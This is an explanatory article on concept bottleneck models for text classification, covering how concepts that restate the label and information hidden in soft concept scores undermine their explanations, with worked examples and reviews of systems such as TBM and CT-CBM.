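# Concepts that restate the label, and label information hidden in concept scores, in concept bottlenecks for text

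## What is a concept bottleneck for text, and where can the label enter it?

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that scores an input on a set of named concepts, then predicts the label from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its current name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and tried it on images. Their models used clinical findings such as bone spurs to grade knee x-rays, and attributes such as wing colour to identify birds. Similar models for faces and animals go back to 2009. The design is now also used for text, where the concepts are things a reader might judge in a document, such as the quality of the food in a restaurant review.

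People use these models because the concept scores also explain the predictions. Someone who wants to know why the model classified a review as negative can look at the scores. But the explanation can fail even when the predictions are accurate. A concept may restate the label, as "expresses positive sentiment" does in a sentiment task. Or a sensible concept's score may carry information about the label that is unrelated to the concept's name.

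### From a review to a label

Suppose the task is to sort restaurant reviews into positive and negative, and the concept vocabulary (the set of named concepts that the model may use) consists of food, service and price. A review reads: "The waiter forgot us twice, but the pasta was wonderful and the bill was fair." The concept scorer turns this text into three numbers, here +1 for food, −1 for service and +1 for price. The prediction layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. With invented weights of 2 for food, 1.5 for service and 0.5 for price, the sum is 2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 1. The predicted label is "positive" because the sum is above zero, and the weighted scores show that good food outweighed bad service.

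Now suppose a human reader notices that "wonderful" was sarcastic. She changes the food score to −1, the sum drops to −3, and the label flips to "negative". Replacing a score by hand like this is called an intervention, and is the design's other main attraction. Koh and colleagues note that an intervention changes a value inside the model, not anything in the world, and that the concept need not cause the label for the correction to help. For example, swelling does not cause arthritis, but a model can predict arthritis better after a doctor corrects its swelling score.

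Text models implement these parts in different ways. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Cheng and colleagues) adds a layer on top of a language model such as BERT, with one neuron per concept (food, ambiance, service) and a linear function above it. *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Text Bottleneck Model (TBM), which prompts GPT-4 with a question about each concept instead of training a scorer. TBM converts each answer into +1, −1 or 0, where 0 covers both "uncertain" and "not mentioned", and a linear or logistic regression then learns the weights. GPT-4 also proposes the concepts, using examples that the current model gets wrong. *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2024)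 also uses a language model to score the concepts, and one version of its system outputs a logical rule instead of weights, such as "good food and good service imply a good restaurant".

On sentiment tasks, a concept bottleneck can lose little accuracy. TBM averaged 89.6% on three sentiment classification datasets, compared with 90.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. The gap was larger on six other tasks, including fake news detection and patent classification, where TBM averaged 74.5% and GPT-3.5 averaged 82.3%. Ludan and colleagues suggest that sentiment is easier to split into separate judgments that can be added up. That is plausible, but sentiment is also the kind of task where a concept can most easily end up restating the label.

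All of this assumes that the food score measures only the food. Whether it does depends a good deal on the form of the scores and on how the developer trains the two parts.

### Soft and hard scores, and three ways to train

A hard score records a concept as present or absent. A soft score is a continuous value, usually a probability such as 0.83, or the raw number (the logit) from which the model computes that probability. The developer can turn a soft score into a hard one by applying a cut-off, for instance by counting any probability above 0.5 as present. TBM's three-valued scores behave much more like hard scores than soft ones.

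Soft scores keep differences that rounding removes. A review that scores 0.97 for food and one that scores 0.71 both count as "good food" after rounding. The gap may reflect how certain the praise of the food is, but it may also reflect the tone of the rest of the review. If it does, a prediction layer that receives the soft score can use that tone.

Koh and colleagues describe three ways to train such a model. Here, x is the text, c is the annotated concept values (the reference values that a person or a language model assigned), y is the label, g is the concept scorer and f is the prediction layer. L_C is the error on concepts and L_Y is the error on labels.

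- **Independent training.** The scorer minimises L_C(g(x), c) and the prediction layer minimises L_Y(f(c), y). The prediction layer learns from annotated values only, and receives the scorer's output for the first time at test time.
- **Sequential training.** The scorer learns exactly as before. The developer then freezes it and trains the prediction layer on its output, minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
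- **Joint training.** Both parts learn at once and minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c). The number λ sets how much concept errors count relative to label errors.

Joint training gives the label a direct path into the scorer. If raising the food score on positive reviews reduces the label error, training will raise it, and only the λ term counteracts this. When λ is zero, nothing ties the scores to their names, and the model is an ordinary black box with concept names attached to some of its neurons. Sequential training removes the direct path because the scorer never receives a label. The prediction layer can still learn any regularities in the scores, which it cannot do under independent training.

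The gains from joint training vary. On bird photographs, Koh and colleagues measured a label error of 24.0% with independent training, 24.3% with sequential and 19.9% with joint, against 17.5% for a standard network without concepts. On knee x-rays, joint training did no better than sequential. The average concept error on the birds stayed between 3.1% and 3.4% under all three regimes, so error rates alone can't explain the gain of about four points there. The scorer may have refined its concepts legitimately, or its scores may carry hidden information about the species.

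Independent training with hard scores is the strict option, but performance falls because the two parts of the model exchange no information during training (*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, 2025). Soft scores are more common because they come close to the accuracy of ordinary models, according to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024).

Papers often use "hard" and "soft" to describe both the scores and the training. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses "hard" for models with binary scores and independent training, and "soft" for models with probabilities and joint training. But *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) allows soft scores under any of the three training regimes. Below, "hard" and "soft" describe only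 the scores. In this sense, a TBM's scores are nearly hard. Its training is roughly sequential, because GPT-4 stays fixed while the regression learns from its answers.

### How much a score reveals about the label

To say that a score carries "too much" information about the label, we need to measure that information. The standard measures are entropy and mutual information.

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty in a quantity before anyone looks at it. For a label Y it is

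H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible labels and p(y) is the share of each. Take 1,000 reviews, half positive and half negative. Each label has probability ½, and log₂ ½ = −1, so H(Y) = ½ + ½ = 1 bit. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If all 1,000 reviews were positive, the entropy would be zero, because there would be nothing left to find out.

Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty which disappears once one knows something else. Scholarpedia's *Mutual information* defines it in these terms, as a reduction in uncertainty that is zero when the two quantities are independent. For a concept value C,

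I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about the label that remains, on average, once C is known.

Suppose annotators marked the food as good in 400 of the 500 positive reviews and in 100 of the 500 negative ones. Among reviews with good food, 80% are positive, and among the rest, 80% are negative. An 80/20 split has an entropy of 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit for the evenly split label, so the annotated food value carries 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits about the label. This information is legitimate because good food is associated with positive reviews, and a concept with no information about the label would be useless for prediction.

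Suppose next that the best cut-off on the soft food score recovers the label for 90% of the positive reviews and 90% of the negative ones. A 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the soft score carries at least 0.53 bits about the label. The annotated value accounts for only 0.28 of them. The other 0.25 bits came from something in the review other than its verdict on the food. Here, "leakage" means this excess, the label information in a predicted score beyond what the annotated value carries.

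By contrast, a concept like "would recommend the restaurant" carries 0.86 bits about the label by itself if its annotated value matches the label in 98% of both classes. A scorer that reproduces those annotations faithfully adds no information about the label, so the leakage is zero. The explanation is still nearly empty, because recommending a restaurant is almost the same as reviewing it positively.

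### Three entry points

The label can enter a text bottleneck through the vocabulary, through the annotated values and through the soft scores.

The label enters the vocabulary when someone, or a language model prompted to suggest useful concepts, includes a concept that effectively restates the label, such as "would recommend". Better annotation or stricter training will not fix such a label-proxy concept, because the problem arises when the concept is chosen, before the model scores any text.

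The label can also enter, less obviously, through the annotated values. An annotator who reads a glowing review that never mentions the bill may still tick "good price" because the review is so warm. The price value then partly reflects the label. An extreme form of this occurs in the bird image data of Koh and colleagues. They found the original attribute annotations noisy and replaced them with a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was annotated as having black wings. The label then determines the annotated values, whatever the individual photograph shows. In their x-ray data, two knees with the same grade could have different findings, so the label did not determine the annotations. In text, the usual worry is that a language model does the annotating, as with the ChatGPT annotations that Tan and colleagues use for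 training.

This route makes leakage harder to test for. Leakage is an excess over the annotated value, so if the annotation already contains the label, the baseline is too high and the excess shrinks. TBM has a related problem because it uses GPT-4's answers as the scores and has no separate annotations to compare them with. Ludan and colleagues had to recruit crowd workers to provide a reference. The median correlation between human and GPT-4 scores across concepts was 0.81 for restaurant reviews but only 0.32 for fake news, so it is unclear what the scores measure outside reviews.

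The last place the label can enter is the soft scores, even when the vocabulary and the annotations are both sound. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with images of handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", their data contained no fours or fives, and the task was to tell odd digits from even. The true concept values were therefore useless and should have allowed only 50% accuracy, but with sequential training the soft scores allowed 69%. Hard scores let through much less label information, but perhaps still some, since the same researchers found that a modest number of random, meaningless hard concepts could together capture more about the images than one might expect.

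### Two meanings of "leakage"

"Leakage" can mean different faults in papers on text and papers on images. In the evaluation of TBM, a concept is leaky if it directly performs the task. Three of the paper's authors judged the concepts for six datasets by majority vote and found that 15% were leaky on average. Nearly all other papers use the term for extra information in the concept scores. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines it this way, though it argues that some leakage is useful. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) uses the same definition and calls leakage the most fundamental drawback of supervised concept learning.

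The two faults are easy to confuse. Ludan and colleagues cite Mahinpei and colleagues for the term but explain it as including the labelling task among the concepts. In Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiment, the concepts had no bearing on the task, which is nearly the opposite fault.

Papers that follow the majority usage also differ in smaller ways. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counts any information from outside the concept set as leakage, whether or not it concerns the label. Parisini and colleagues separate information about the label from information about other concepts, as when the food score also reveals the quality of the service, and *Measuring What Matters* (2026) adopts their two measures. Here, "leakage" on its own means leakage of information about the label, and concepts that perform the task are always called "label-proxy concepts".

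The separate names matter in practice because a remedy for one problem does not fix the other. Rounding every score to yes or no would remove much of the leakage from the food score, but "would recommend" would still restate the label. Removing "would recommend" from the vocabulary does not reduce the leakage in the food score, and under joint training it may increase it, since training then has fewer concepts through which to reduce the label error.

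## When does a concept only restate the label?

In a sentiment task, the concept "expresses positive sentiment" clearly restates the label, but "good food" does not. Many concepts that people and language models propose fall between the two. Whether they count as restatements depends on whether a concept has to match the label in its wording, in the texts it applies to, or in the work of judging it.

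A concept restates the label in its wording when its definition paraphrases the label's definition. A person can check this without data, either by reading the two definitions or by using an embedding model to turn each into a list of numbers and measuring how close the lists are.

Judged by extension, a concept restates the label when it is true of almost the same texts as the label. The check compares concept values with labels across a sample of texts that have both, regardless of what the concept means.

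A concept restates the label in function when a reader has to do the task to judge the concept. To decide whether a review expresses positive sentiment, a reader weighs the praise against the complaints to reach an overall verdict, which is what the label records. To decide whether the food was good, she needs only the sentences about the food. Function is the hardest of these criteria to check because it depends on how someone reaches an answer, and two people can reach the same answer in different ways.

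A concept's function also matters most for the explanation. A concept bottleneck should split one difficult judgment into several easier ones that a user can check separately. If one of the concepts repeats the difficult judgment, the user learns only that the model predicted "positive" because the scorer scored the text as positive. A concept is therefore a label proxy when judging it amounts to doing the task. Being worded like the label and applying to many of the same texts are both evidence that a concept is a proxy, but neither is conclusive.

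### Six cases

| Concept | Task | Same wording? | Same texts? | Same work? | Label proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses positive sentiment | Review sentiment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer Recommendation | Star rating | No | Roughly | Depends on the question | Usually |
| Mention of sports terminology | Sports news or not | Nearly | Nearly | Mostly | Yes |
| Contains a final game score | Sports news or not | No | No | No | No |
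| Overpriced | Review sentiment | No | No | Partly | No, but "value for money" comes close |
| Contains a threat | Toxicity | No | No | No | No, it is part of what the label means |

"Customer Recommendation" and "Food Quality" are the most important TBM concepts in Ludan and colleagues' worked example for restaurant reviews. On Yelp reviews, the error fell sharply when TBM added "Customer Recommendation", and they present being able to see which concept brought the improvement as an advantage of the design. But a recommendation is close to a rating, though coarser than a five-star scale. The review in the worked example scores +1 for recommendation, while the model predicts three stars.

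Whether "Customer Recommendation" is a proxy by function depends on the question used to define it. A reader can answer "Does the reviewer say that they recommend the restaurant?" by looking for such a sentence, and can answer "not mentioned" if there is none. To answer "Would this customer recommend the restaurant?", the reader has to weigh everything in the review. Each TBM concept comes with a question and a guide to the possible answers, so an auditor should read those as well as the name.

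*Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement* (Wang, Xu and Yang, 2026) gives "mention of sports terminology" as an example of a concept that is easy to apply but explains nothing. Spotting a sports term can involve classifying the article, because words like "pitch", "draft" and "penalty" are sports terms in some articles but not in others, and a reader often decides which by working out what the article is about.

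"Contains a final game score", another of their examples, refers to a concrete fact. Articles about injuries or transfers may have no score, so the concept misses many sports articles. In a corpus of only match reports and stock market news, though, it would identify the sports articles almost perfectly. Its extension would then nearly match the label's, even though its definition and the work of judging it would be the same. This is a weakness of extension as a criterion, because the result can change with the dataset.

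"Overpriced" combines a fact about the bill with an opinion about what the meal was worth. Read narrowly, it covers complaints about price, and a positive review can contain one. When TBM added a similar concept, "Mention of Overpricing", the error barely changed. Broader versions are more of a problem because scoring them can require most of the judgment that goes into the overall rating. Ludan and colleagues print part of GPT-4's answer on "Price to Quality Ratio" for a review of a sushi restaurant. GPT-4 listed the sushi, the interior and the drink menu as evidence of good value, and the price and the absent waiters as evidence against it.

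The concept "contains a threat" is linked to the label "toxic" by definition, because toxicity guidelines usually count threats as toxic. But the concept covers only a small part of the label, and deciding whether a comment contains a threat is easier than deciding whether it is toxic in any way. A user who sees this concept also learns what kind of toxicity the model found.

If a vocabulary contained every kind of toxicity in the guidelines, such as threats, insults and slurs, these concepts would together determine the label. The explanation would still be good, because each concept is a separate judgment that a user can check. A catch-all such as "contains other harmful language" would spoil the explanation. One of the sample concepts in TBM's prompt, "explicit language" for a toxicity task, is partly a catch-all, since it covers profanity, sexual language, slurs and derogatory terms.

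### Spurious cues and strong evidence

A concept can also predict the label very well without being a proxy. It may be strong evidence for the label, or it may be a spurious cue, which predicts the label in one dataset for reasons unrelated to what the label means.

TBM found spurious cues in SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. The task is to decide whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. TBM's concepts included "Hypothesis Truthfulness" and "Premise Verification", each of which concerns only one sentence. One sentence alone doesn't determine how the two are related, but it helps predict the label in SNLI, and Ludan and colleagues note that this bias was already well known.

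A spurious cue harms the model, but it can still be useful in an explanation. A large weight on "Hypothesis Truthfulness" shows the reader that the model relies on a quirk of the dataset, while a large weight on "expresses positive sentiment" gives the reader nothing to act on. A filter that removed concepts because they predict the label suspiciously well would therefore discard some informative explanations along with the empty ones.

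Strong evidence is harder to tell from a proxy. It helps to hold the concept fixed and ask whether the label could still change, and why. A review can praise the food and still be negative because the waiter was rude, so "good food" is evidence. If a review expresses positive sentiment but is labeled "negative", someone has probably made a mistake, so "positive sentiment" restates the label. For threats, the answer depends on whether the comment contains one. A threat makes a comment toxic, but a comment without one may be toxic for many other reasons.

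This test also has borderline cases. For the sports category of AG News, a standard news dataset, TBM produced the concept "mention of athlete or sports team", which had a correlation of 0.94 with the label. Wang and colleagues treat it as a near-paraphrase, but it seems to function more as strong evidence for the label. A reader can recognise a team's name without classifying the article, and a report on the sale of a football club could mention a team and still be business news. The correlation alone doesn't show whether it is so high because such articles are rare in AG News or because the language model that scored the concept judged the article's topic instead of looking for teams.

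### Agreement between annotators and a limit on correlation

Wang and colleagues turn the requirement into a two-part criterion that a program can apply. The first part is conceptual clarity: two annotators who see only the concept's definition must agree on which texts it applies to. The second is label disentanglement: the concept's values must not correlate too strongly with the label on texts that played no part in choosing the concept. In symbols, a concept f passes if

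κ(f) ≥ κ* and |ρ(f, y)| ≤ τ,

where κ is Cohen's kappa, ρ is the Pearson correlation, y is the label, and κ* and τ are thresholds.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate that chance alone would produce, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Suppose two annotators each mark half of the texts as praising the food, and agree on 90% of them. Chance would give 50% agreement, so κ = (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8. Wang and colleagues require at least 0.70, a conventional threshold for substantial agreement. A rare concept can fall below this threshold even when annotators almost always agree. If each annotator marks 3 of 100 comments as threats, and 2 of those are the same, they agree on 98% of the comments. But chance would give about 94% agreement, so κ is about 0.66.

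Requiring annotators to agree on a concept doesn't directly detect label proxies, since they can easily agree on "mention of sports terminology". Wang and colleagues argue that the requirement helps indirectly, because annotators tend to disagree on borderline cases when a definition is as abstract as "is the tone ironic?", so some paraphrases of the label fail. This should happen more often when the label is sarcasm than when it is sports.

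The limit on correlation corresponds to extension. Wang and colleagues do not propose a single correct value for τ, which sets how strict the limit is. They say that a lower value favours narrow concepts, while a higher one admits broad concepts that are closer to the label. They did not apply the limit in their own experiments, but they called a concept a near-paraphrase if its correlation exceeded 0.60.

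Some invented examples illustrate a limit of 0.60 on a concept's correlation with the label. If "expresses positive sentiment" matches the label for 98% of the reviews in each of two equally large classes, the correlation is 0.96, and the concept fails. If 150 of 500 sports articles and 5 of 500 other articles contain a final game score, the correlation is 0.40, and that concept passes. If 1,000 of 10,000 comments are toxic, and only 30 comments, all toxic, contain a threat, the correlation is 0.16, and the concept passes again. These results are all reasonable. But a "good food" concept that matches the label for 80% of the reviews in each class has a correlation of exactly 0.60, and would fail if the restaurant's customers cared slightly more about food.

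The criterion can also miss proxies. On iSarcasm, a sarcasm dataset, one of TBM's concepts was "mock sincerity", which is close to a definition of sarcasm. On its own, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.713, compared with 0.705 for all six of TBM's concepts together, so it functions as a proxy. Yet none of TBM's concepts on this dataset had a correlation with the true label above 0.60, presumably because the language model that scored them was not very good at detecting sarcasm, and scoring errors weaken a proxy's correlation with the label. A limit on correlation therefore works worst on difficult tasks, where a user might most want to know what the model's judgment is based on.

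Wang and colleagues use two further checks outside the formal criterion. They use an embedding model to compare the concept's definition with the question that the label answers, which tests wording. They also have human raters judge how much the concept gives away the answer, which comes closest to testing function.

### Why generated vocabularies attract proxies

A developer who writes the vocabulary by hand can leave the label out. Automatic methods usually search for concepts that help predict the label, and no concept predicts it better than one that restates it. TBM, for example, starts with an empty vocabulary and repeats the same steps for 30 rounds.

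1. TBM looks for training texts that the current concepts fail to separate. It compares each text with the ten texts whose concept scores are most similar, and picks the 20 texts whose neighbourhoods have the highest average error. In the first round, with no scores to compare, it picks texts at random.
2. GPT-4 receives these texts with their correct labels, a description of the dataset and the meaning of each label, and proposes a new concept. It also sees which concepts TBM has already accepted or rejected.
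3. A second prompt has GPT-4 fix problems in the proposal, such as a leading question or overlapping answers.
4. GPT-4 scores the training texts on the new concept, and TBM trains a new prediction layer with this concept added.
5. TBM keeps the concept if the new model beats the old one by a set margin on 100 randomly chosen training texts.

Ludan and colleagues illustrate the process with two reviews that both praise the food and atmosphere, although one gives three stars and the other five. The three-star review complains about the limited menu, so "Menu Variety" separates them, and this is the kind of concept the loop should find. But "overall quality of the restaurant" would also separate them, along with most other pairs with different ratings. The earlier steps would not exclude it, and it would pass the final step more easily than "Menu Variety".

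The prompts do little to discourage this. The generation prompt describes good concepts as "those that separate texts with one label from another", which also accurately describes a label proxy. The improvement prompt's checklist covers matters such as clear answers and overlap with other concepts, but not overlap with the label. The prompt's first example, for a set of product reviews, corrects the possible answers for a concept called "review sentiment" but keeps the concept.

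A printed prompt for fake news detection shows that TBM had already accepted "Misleading Information", "Misleading Language" and "Non-credible Sources", among others, and had rejected "Misleading Headlines". GPT-4 next proposed "Misleading Information in the Title". Deciding whether an article contains false or misleading statements is very close to deciding whether it is fake. The list is also repetitive, perhaps because once the vocabulary covers the broad question, variations on it are the easiest concepts to propose.

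Five runs on the same restaurant data suggest that the loop favors label proxies. The final models had mean squared errors of 0.43, 0.48, 0.29, 0.36 and 0.48. Ludan and colleagues note that the two models with the lowest errors both contained concepts that leak the label, such as "Dining Experience" and "Overall Restaurant Quality". Five runs are few, and the vocabularies also differed in other ways. Still, a developer who chose among these models by error alone would have picked one with a label proxy.

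Prompting a language model for concepts class by class probably makes them more likely to restate the label. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) reports that Label-Free CBM, a method for images, uses GPT-3 to list concepts that help to recognise the classes. This works for birds, because one can describe a species' beak and wings without naming the species. But "satisfied customer" and "enthusiastic tone" are correct answers to a prompt about what is typical of a positive review, and both are close to synonyms for the label. The prompt contains the class name but no texts that would point the model towards menus or waiters.

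### Selection by importance and identifiability

Bhan and colleagues' own system, CT-CBM, keeps the label out of the proposal stage. A small language model lists the topics of each text without seeing its label. CT-CBM then groups similar topics into broader concepts and has the language model name each group. The label comes in afterwards, when the system chooses which concepts to use. Each candidate c receives the score

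i(c) × g(c),

where i is importance and g is identifiability.

CT-CBM measures both inside a classifier, such as BERT, that the developer has already trained on the task. The classifier turns each text into an embedding. To find a direction for the concept, CT-CBM subtracts the average embedding of the texts without the concept from the average embedding of the texts with it. It then uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each coordinate of a text's embedding contributes to the classifier's output for the correct label. Importance measures how closely these contributions line up with the concept's direction, ignoring the sign and averaging over the training texts.

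To measure identifiability, CT-CBM projects each text onto the concept's direction and predicts that the concept is present if the result is above the median. It compares these predictions with the annotations using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of texts predicted to have the concept that do have it) and recall (the share of texts with the concept that are predicted to have it).

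A label proxy is likely to do well on both counts. Training has already taught the classifier to separate the classes, so the direction of a proxy will roughly follow that separation, where the contributions to the correct label are large. The median rule gives proxies a further advantage in a balanced two-class task. By construction, it predicts the concept in half of the texts. If the concept is really present in a share p of them, with p no larger than one half, the best possible F1 score is

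4p / (1 + 2p).

A concept that matches the label of a balanced two-class task is present in half the texts (p = 0.5) and can reach a perfect score of 1. A concept present in 10% of texts can't score above 0.33, and a threat concept present in 3% can't score above 0.11, however easy it is to detect. These limits follow from the formula alone. Bhan and colleagues did not test whether their system, CT-CBM, selects label proxies. It groups concepts that occur in the same texts and draws on different groups, which may make it less likely to fill the vocabulary with near-copies of one proxy.

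The importance score seems to have little effect on how accurately the model predicts labels. When Bhan and colleagues replaced it with random numbers, average accuracy went from 90.6% to 90.5% on AG News and from 92.7% to 91.7% on film genres. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, it stayed at 99.5%. But the average F1 score for concept detection fell from 92.9% to 78.6% on DBpedia and from 84.5% to 71.9% on film genres, although it barely changed on AG News. A developer who weakened this part of the rule to keep proxies out could therefore get less reliable concept scores.

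Keeping labels out of the proposal stage helps less when the labels are topics. CT-CBM's concepts for AG News include "Financial terms related to money", which overlaps with the business class in the same way that sports terminology overlaps with the sports class. The prompt for naming groups includes an example in which football, basketball and tennis are named "sport", which is also an AG News class.

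### How common are label proxies?

In the main audit of generated concepts for text (Ludan et al., 2023), three co-authors judged 15% of TBM's concepts leaky, 25% redundant, 9% problematic in difficulty, 6% too subjective and 1% irrelevant. GPT-4 almost always found concepts related to the label, and the more common risk was that they were too close to it.

Poem Sentiment was the worst of the six datasets, with high error rates on almost everything except relevance. This may be partly because its texts are single verses. A line of poetry offers fewer separate things to judge than a restaurant review, which discusses food, service and price, so a model asked for new concepts may soon have little left to propose except the feeling the line expresses. For hate speech concepts, the main problem was redundancy.

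The audit's annotators had built the system and knew its purpose, and the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed. They judged whether each concept leaks the task, yes or no, but their guide had no rule for cases like "Customer Recommendation". They also rated whether judging the concept is easier than the labelling task, about as hard, or harder. This rating came closer to testing function, because one would expect a proxy to be about as hard to judge as the label. But the paper combines the difficulty ratings into one figure, so readers can't see how many concepts were rated "about as hard" or whether the annotators also called them leaky.

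A share of 15% may also understate the problem, because it counts all concepts equally regardless of their weight in the prediction. In a vocabulary of 20 concepts, it would mean three proxies, but even one can provide most of the accuracy. When Wang and colleagues ran TBM on the AG News sports task, it produced just two concepts and a balanced accuracy of 0.980. "Mention of athlete or sports team" alone reached 0.972. If that concept counts as a proxy, the share of proxies is 50%, although that one concept achieves nearly all of the accuracy by itself.

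Their 2026 study includes a newer audit of TBM, in which GPT-4o-mini proposed and scored the concepts on ten tasks. On four tasks, all from AG News, at least one concept correlated with the label above 0.60. They also recruited 38 outside raters through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, with at least three usable raters per task. After seeing two reference examples, the raters scored each concept from 1 (it practically gives the answer) to 5 (it is independent of the answer). On iSarcasm, four of TBM's six concepts received a score of 1: "mock sincerity", "subtle irony", "exaggerated emotional tone" and "emotional inconsistency".

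Using outside raters is better than having authors judge their own system, but Wang and colleagues still had a stake in the result because they were comparing TBM with their own method. It is also hard to tell whether the problem has grown or shrunk since 2023, because average ratings can't be converted into a share of leaky concepts, and the tasks and the language model changed too. Neither audit covers the stronger models available by late 2026. Those models may well be better at avoiding label proxies when a prompt tells them to, but TBM's prompts never included that instruction.

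## How can a correct concept score hide the label?

Soft scores can carry the label into the prediction even when no concept in the vocabulary is a proxy for the label and the scorer judges every concept correctly.

### A worked example

Take the concept "mentions service" in a sentiment task. Suppose that positive and negative reviews mention service equally often, and that each of the four combinations of concept and label makes up a quarter of the data. The table also includes a redundant concept, "mentions staff", which is true of exactly the same reviews.

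| Review | "Mentions service" | "Mentions staff" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service mentioned, positive | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| Service mentioned, negative | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Service absent, positive | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Service absent, negative | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

These numbers are invented, but a scorer could easily produce similar ones. Happy customers may write "the service was great", while unhappy ones may describe a forty-minute wait without using the word "service", so the scorer's confidence is slightly lower for the unhappy customers' reviews.

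When the scores for "mentions service" are rounded at a cut-off of 0.5, every one is correct. The rounded scores are useless for predicting sentiment, because half of the reviews that mention service are positive, and so are half of those that don't.

The soft score does better. If the prediction layer labels a review positive whenever the score is above 0.8, it is right about three of the four groups, or 75% of the reviews. No single threshold beats that, but a decision tree can apply several thresholds in turn and would get every label right, because the four scores are all different. The soft score carries 1 bit of information about the label, and all of it is leakage because the annotated value carries 0 bits.

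A linear layer would miss most of the hidden label information. The four scores are symmetric around 0.5, so logistic regression puts its boundary there and gets only half of the labels right. Someone who tested this concept alone with a linear layer could conclude that it does not leak the label.

The redundant concept's scores are the same for positive and negative reviews, so it leaks nothing by itself. But subtracting it from the service score removes the part that reflects whether the review mentions service and leaves only the part that reflects sentiment. With weights of 10 and −10, the sum is +1 for every positive review and −1 for every negative one, so the two concepts classify sentiment perfectly, even though neither has anything to do with sentiment and both are scored without error.

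The resulting explanation makes no sense. For a positive review that mentions service, it shows +9 for "mentions service" and −8 for "mentions staff", which wrongly suggests that customers liked the service but disliked the staff.

Hiding the label in this way adds very little to the concept error during training. A common measure of concept error is the log loss, which averages −ln p, where p is the probability that the scorer gave to the correct answer. The service scores in the table have an average loss of 0.231, and a scorer that gave 0.8 and 0.2 regardless of sentiment would have a loss of 0.223. Hiding the label therefore raises the concept loss by 0.008, but it can reduce the loss on the label from 0.693, the value for a coin toss, almost to zero. Under joint training, λ (the weight on concept errors) would have to exceed about 80 before the scorer that ignores sentiment had the lower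 total loss.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* attributes leakage to the training objective, which rewards each score for containing its concept but does not penalise it for containing anything else. The paper says that, in the worst case, the value from which the model reads a concept could encode the entire input and still meet the objective.

### The first experiments

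None of the founding experiments used text. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used the knee x-rays, which have ten clinical concepts, to train models that could each use only one concept. For comparison, it trained an "oracle" to predict the severity grade from the annotated value of the same concept. A model that relies only on that concept should not do much better than its oracle.

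The jointly trained models did far better for each of the ten concepts. With only the tenth concept, the oracle's root mean square error on the grade was 0.80 and the joint model's was 0.44. A joint model with all ten concepts reached 0.42, so a single score predicted the grade nearly as well as ten.

Sequential and independent models, whose scorers never receive a label, stayed close to the oracle. But the sequential models had a lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts and tied on the other, which is odd because they use only predicted values. Some of this may be harmless, because the x-ray concepts are graded and a prediction between two grades may be a finer measurement than the annotation.

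Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influence a score. On bird photographs, the score for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird. Espinosa Zarlenga says these maps show that soft scores let the prediction layer use other information. The comparison with the oracle is better evidence, because the maps looked much the same under independent training.

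Mahinpei and colleagues then showed that a scorer can leak label information without receiving any labels. In their digit experiment, which used sequential training, scores for "is a four" and "is a five" predicted whether other digits were odd or even. They explain that a trained scorer draws a boundary between inputs with the concept and inputs without it, and the score depends on an input's distance from that boundary. Two inputs on the same side can lie at different distances, and the distance may be related to the label. The "is a four" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the digit images vary, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

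Mahinpei and colleagues also built a synthetic dataset of points in a plane with three mutually exclusive concepts. The annotated concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. The scorer identified the right concept for only 87.0% of the points, yet a prediction layer trained on its outputs predicted the label with 95.9% accuracy. When they mapped those outputs to the range from 0 to 1, label accuracy fell to 89.5%. The concepts and the data were the same both times, so we can't use a bottleneck's accuracy to measure how relevant its concepts are.

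In another experiment, they replaced meaningful concepts with random ones. Each concept indicated which side of a random plane an image fell on, and the task was again to tell odd digits from even.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard scores | Accuracy with soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* wrongly reports that Mahinpei and colleagues found significantly more leakage from hard scores than from soft ones. In their experiments, soft scores were more predictive at every number of concepts tested, and the gap grew from 3.4 to 14.1 points. The survey's error may come from a remark in their paper that even hard concepts can encode more than intended. But if the annotated value of a random concept helps to predict the label, that information is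 not leakage in the sense used here.

However, rounding removes the label information only from scores that are correct. If a scorer wrongly marks service as "mentioned" more often in positive reviews than in negative ones, its errors still carry label information after rounding.

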